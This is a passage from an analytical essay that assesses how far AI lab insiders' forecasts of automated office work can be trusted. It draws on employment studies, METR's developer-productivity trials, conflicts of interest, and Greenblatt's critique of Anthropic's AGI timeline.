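Employment figures do not show the widespread job losses that a cheap and capable drop-in worker would be expected to cause. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in August 2026 that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers, but the title of their paper begins *No Widespread Displacement*. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, is more favourable. It reports that demand is shifting between kinds of work and that AI-related projects have larger budgets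 and involve more hours. OpenAI has an interest in that conclusion, and growth in AI-related projects does not rule out losses elsewhere. Neither study can show whether firms keep their staff because agents cannot do the work or because the firms have not yet learned to use them. Two remarks from the podcast bear on the second explanation. Douglas admitted that when a model failed at something, he usually did it himself, and Patel observed that people will spend weeks giving feedback to a new employee but give up on a model in minutes.

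## How much is the inside view worth?

The forecasts of a drop-in office worker extend to 2027 and 2030, so for now their credibility depends partly on who made them. Douglas and Bricken had seen models and experiments that the public had not. They also worked for a company that benefits when people expect a lot from its products.

### What outsiders can check

Some of the researchers' evidence was unpublished. Bricken told Patel that FutureHouse had used AI to discover a drug and was patenting it, though he had only heard about this in conversation. He also knew of two people who had written long books with language models and probably wanted to remain anonymous. An early internal version of Claude's computer use had planned a camping trip for him, including navigating a government booking site. Outsiders could examine the drug once FutureHouse announced it, but not the books while their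 writers are unnamed. They can ask a released model to plan a similar camping trip, but one success is little evidence of how often it fails.

Schulman had offered the same kind of evidence a year earlier. He told Patel that early versions of ChatGPT generated false claims that they could send emails or call an Uber, and that about 30 training examples corrected this, including for many other abilities the models lacked. If so, this is a striking example of generalization, but he was giving the number from memory. He also said he knew of no public results on whether training on code improves reasoning in general, and that this was hard to study because nobody can afford to pre-train many large models for comparison.

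Bricken also thought the abilities of agents were no longer a matter of speculation and said, "If people are skeptical, I'd encourage using Claude Code". This is the easiest inside evidence to check, because anyone can subscribe. But a user learns only whether the agent seems to help with their own work, and has no record of how long the same work would have taken without it.

Outsiders have much more trouble checking claims about how little effort a problem has had, such as Douglas's estimate that one person could solve tax preparation in a month. Bricken said he had five projects for visiting research fellows but was supervising only one, and that his team had grown sixfold without catching up with the obvious work. Outsiders can't tell a problem nobody has tried from one that several people tried and quietly abandoned. Even an insider can misjudge a problem, since problems often look easy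 until somebody works on them.

Finally, the researchers could not discuss some topics. Douglas said he couldn't really talk about how laboratories divided their spending between human help and computation. An employee has good reason to keep this secret, but it would be some of the best evidence on whether teaching models task by task is affordable. The prices that environment suppliers later disclosed provide only part of this information.

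### Reasons to trust them

Researchers at a laboratory use new models before release and see how scores change during training. If RL is still steadily improving a model while the public has only the previous version, these researchers have an advantage in forecasting the next few months.

Douglas also seemed to care about being accurate. He volunteered that his 2024 diagnosis of what held agents back was probably wrong, and that he had expected too much of computer use. He gave dates for his predictions, and he urged governments to build tests for other office work like those that exist for software, which would make his forecast easier to disprove.

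Douglas's software forecast turned out well, but this is weaker evidence of inside knowledge than it seems. Anyone who extended METR's long-run trend from early 2025 would have predicted a 50 percent time horizon of about five hours by May 2026, which falls within his range of a couple of hours to a day. Progress was faster than that trend, but his forecast was too broad to show that he expected the faster pace.

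Insiders sometimes underestimate progress too. Schulman told Patel that AI had progressed faster since GPT-2 than he expected. He believed in larger models back then, but not enough to change what his team worked on until GPT-3.

### Reasons to discount their views

Employees of AI companies often own shares in them, and the shares are worth more if investors believe that AI will soon do most office work. When Bricken recommended a start-up that Anthropic had invested in, Patel teased him, "Anything to get your equity up, huh?" Money can affect even an honest person's judgement, because people tend to examine welcome conclusions less closely than unwelcome ones.

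Selection could produce the same optimism even if nobody owned shares. Someone who expects AI to stall is less likely to join an AI lab, and an employee who comes to expect it is more likely to leave. Bricken described trying to persuade a talented friend to leave a career in biology for AI. If a company recruits mostly people who already believe in rapid progress, their agreement adds little evidence for it.

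The researchers are also unusually good at using the tools they build. Bricken may well be right that a well-instructed model can do more than most users assume, but an accounts department doesn't have an AI researcher to write its instructions. His results with a model in 2025 were therefore a poor guide to what an ordinary employer could get from one.

Scale AI, a data supplier, was one of the episode's three sponsors. It would benefit if laboratories followed the guests' argument and paid for data on every office task. There is no sign that the sponsorship influenced what anyone said, and Patel argued against the guests' claim during the interview.

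### Forecasts that are hard to fail

Douglas qualified his forecast about taxes with "If someone at one of the labs cares about it." Patel objected most sharply to this qualification, saying that the forecast was not a real prediction. Bricken defended it, saying that the task was not very hard and somebody only had to connect the model to the right accounts. Patel answered that he wanted to know whether anyone would do that.

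The condition makes a large difference to the odds. Suppose Douglas was 90 percent sure that a model could do taxes if a laboratory worked on the problem, but thought there was only a 30 percent chance that one would. If the model could not learn the job otherwise, the overall chance would be 0.9 × 0.3, or 27 percent. An employer deciding whether to hire an accountant needs the overall chance. The condition also makes the forecast hard to disprove. If models still can't do taxes, Douglas can say that nobody cared enough, and outsiders can't check this because they can't see what the laboratories worked on.

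The "escape patch" on the computer-use forecast has the same weakness, since it depends on how companies divided their staff between coding and everything else. But Douglas stated it in advance and said he did not expect to need it, which is much better than making an excuse afterwards. The main forecast is also hard to judge, because neither man said what share of a job a drop-in worker must do, how often it may fail or who may correct it. In May 2027, two people could disagree about whether the same agent qualified.

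### Feeling faster and being faster

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial that showed how badly users can misjudge AI coding tools (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The 16 developers in the trial had worked on large public software projects for an average of five years. They listed real improvements they wanted to make and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for each one. When AI was allowed, using it was optional, and they mostly used Cursor, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

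The table shows what people expected, what the developers felt afterwards, and what happened over 246 tasks. The last column applies each figure to a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

| Estimate | Change in time with AI | Time for a 100-minute task |
|---|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, forecast | −39% | 61 minutes |
| 54 machine-learning experts, forecast | −38% | 62 minutes |
| Developers, before the tasks | −24% | 76 minutes |
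| Developers, after the study | −20% | 80 minutes |
| Measured | +19% | 119 minutes |

The developers were slower with AI but believed it had made them faster. They were otherwise reasonable at estimating, since the tasks they expected to take long usually did. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent less time writing code and searching for information, but more time giving instructions, waiting and checking the output. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions.

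The experts' mistake matters more for the podcast forecasts. Some of the machine-learning experts worked at frontier laboratories, and all had a detailed description of the study and were offered a cash reward for accuracy. As a group, they missed by 57 percentage points. Patel recorded his interview during the months of the trial, so Bricken was advising sceptics to trust their own experience while trained users of similar tools were wrong about the direction of the effect.

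The trial does not show that AI slowed most programmers, even at the time. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the developers knew them so well that they had little to gain from help. Becker and colleagues thought AI might well speed up people starting a new project or working on unfamiliar code.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks now took the returning developers an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. For the new developers, the estimate was 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more, so both results are consistent with AI having no effect.

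The second trial probably understates the benefit, because the people and tasks that gained most from AI tended to drop out. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI, and the pay had fallen from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take him two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR thinks AI was likely speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much. The reluctance to work without AI is evidence that developers value it, although developers in the first trial also liked tools that were slowing them down.

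METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. Speed can increase more than value because AI makes some unimportant jobs very quick. For example, a researcher might build a chart in an hour instead of a day but have little use for it.

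METR's own staff, who knew the results of the first trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They may have been more realistic than the others, or they may have given the trial too much weight. METR also examined seven people who put the gain at ten times or more on at least two questions. It found public examples of work by only two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated. Only about 2 percent of the people it emailed replied, so the survey may not represent technical workers as a whole.

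### Insiders who disagree

People who have led this research hold different views. Schulman told Patel that training on long tasks might go quite far, but doubted it would be enough for AGI. Karpathy put AGI about a decade away in October 2025. Sutskever thought the field first needed new research ideas. He now runs a company devoted to finding them, so he too has a stake in his conclusion.

In July 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that agents had advanced more slowly than he expected. Meta was spending heavily on AI, so the remark went against the company's interests and deserves more weight than a boast would. But it is one executive's impression, and it may partly reflect the progress of Meta's own models.

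Views also differ within Anthropic, so an outsider who wants to defer to the insiders has to choose among them. Ryan Greenblatt, the safety researcher who replied to Patel's June essay, knew of nobody at the company except Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark who expected AGI as early as its official forecast, although many employees expected it only somewhat later.

### An outside check on Anthropic's date

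Greenblatt examined that official forecast in late 2025, in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. Anthropic had told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It used the term for systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can work on their own for weeks, with enough computing power available to run millions of copies of them.

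Greenblatt found that the company expressed different levels of confidence in different documents. Its blog post said "we expect" such systems by then and cited an essay by Amodei, which said only that they could come as early as 2026 and might take much longer. The company's formal submission to the government said that they "could emerge as soon as" late 2026 or 2027. Greenblatt took the forecast to mean a probability of about 50 percent.

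He also said that powerful AI should be able to do virtually all AI research and development, most scientific research that people can do remotely, and the great majority of remote office jobs. If AI systems are obviously incapable of all three by July 2027, he said, the forecast has failed. He put its chance of success at about 6 percent.

A single result would not settle which forecaster was better. Suppose a reader starts out trusting the 50 percent forecast and the 6 percent forecast equally. Failure has a probability of 0.5 under the first forecast and 0.94 under the second, so after a failure the reader's trust in the first would fall to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.94), or about 35 percent. After a success, it would rise to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.06), or about 89 percent.

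Forecasts for the months in between would help readers decide sooner, but Greenblatt complained that Anthropic had made hardly any. So he worked out what Anthropic's date implied by compressing the timeline of *AI 2027*, a published scenario of very rapid progress. The table gives his results for research engineers, who write the code for AI experiments.

| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | Tasks that AI completes more often than not |
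|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | A day's work for an engineer |
| June 2026 | almost 3 times | Two weeks' work |
| September 2026 | about 5 times | Many months' work |
| December 2026 | full automation | All research engineering |
| March 2027 | powerful AI | Almost all intellectual work |

Redwood Research published his own expectations alongside these. He thought December 2026 would look roughly like the first row, mainly because METR's trend pointed to a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours by then. He halved METR's figures because he guessed that real engineering tasks inside a company were harder.

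He was too cautious about task length. METR measured a task length of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, nine months earlier than he had expected. By his conversion, that is a working day of engineering inside a company, which matches the first row of the fast timeline. The insiders therefore look better than their critic on this measure. Public measurements cannot test the later rows, because 16 hours is about the limit of METR's test.

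The reading does not address Greenblatt's other reasons for doubt. AI often takes more than a year to go from beating competent professionals to beating the best ones. He expected the last few missing skills to be particularly hard to train, and thought there might be another one to four years between automating engineering and powerful AI. He still thought systems at least this capable were more likely than not within ten years.

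### What Anthropic reports about itself

Anthropic is a favourable place for automation because its work is mostly code, its staff know the tools, and it can use its models before anyone else. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026. In September, it said that Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led, so outsiders can't easily check those ratings.

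The figure for code is high, but Amodei had expected more. He said in early 2025 that AI would write 90 percent of code within three to six months, and might write essentially all of it within a year. Greenblatt believed the first forecast had failed, though he called the situation complicated, and he thought lines of code were a poor measure of useful work. According to Redwood Research, Anthropic's employees reported a speed-up of only 20 to 40 percent in late 2025, when Claude was probably already writing most of the code they committed.

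Staff estimates like these rest on small samples. METR notes that Anthropic surveyed fewer than 20 people for each of two later models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and polled 130 on Slack for Mythos. The developer trial also gives reason to doubt people's estimates of their own speed.

Anthropic has also reported finding no sustained doubling in the speed of its research, which is compatible with the other figures. Suppose the 26 percent of work that Claude leads once took 26 percent of the researchers' time and now takes none. Research would then run 1 ÷ (1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. To double the speed, Claude would have to remove half of the work, and people still have to choose the experiments and wait for them to run. Greenblatt estimated that even if engineers became ten times as fast, AI progress might speed up by only about 70 percent.

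The finding makes Anthropic a more credible source, because a company that wanted only to impress investors could have published just the 80 percent figure. It also tempers the office-work forecast, since by the summer of 2026 people still led about three quarters of the work at a company unusually well placed to automate it. But the share that Claude led had grown from almost nothing in six months, and Douglas and Bricken were better placed than most to foresee that kind of change.
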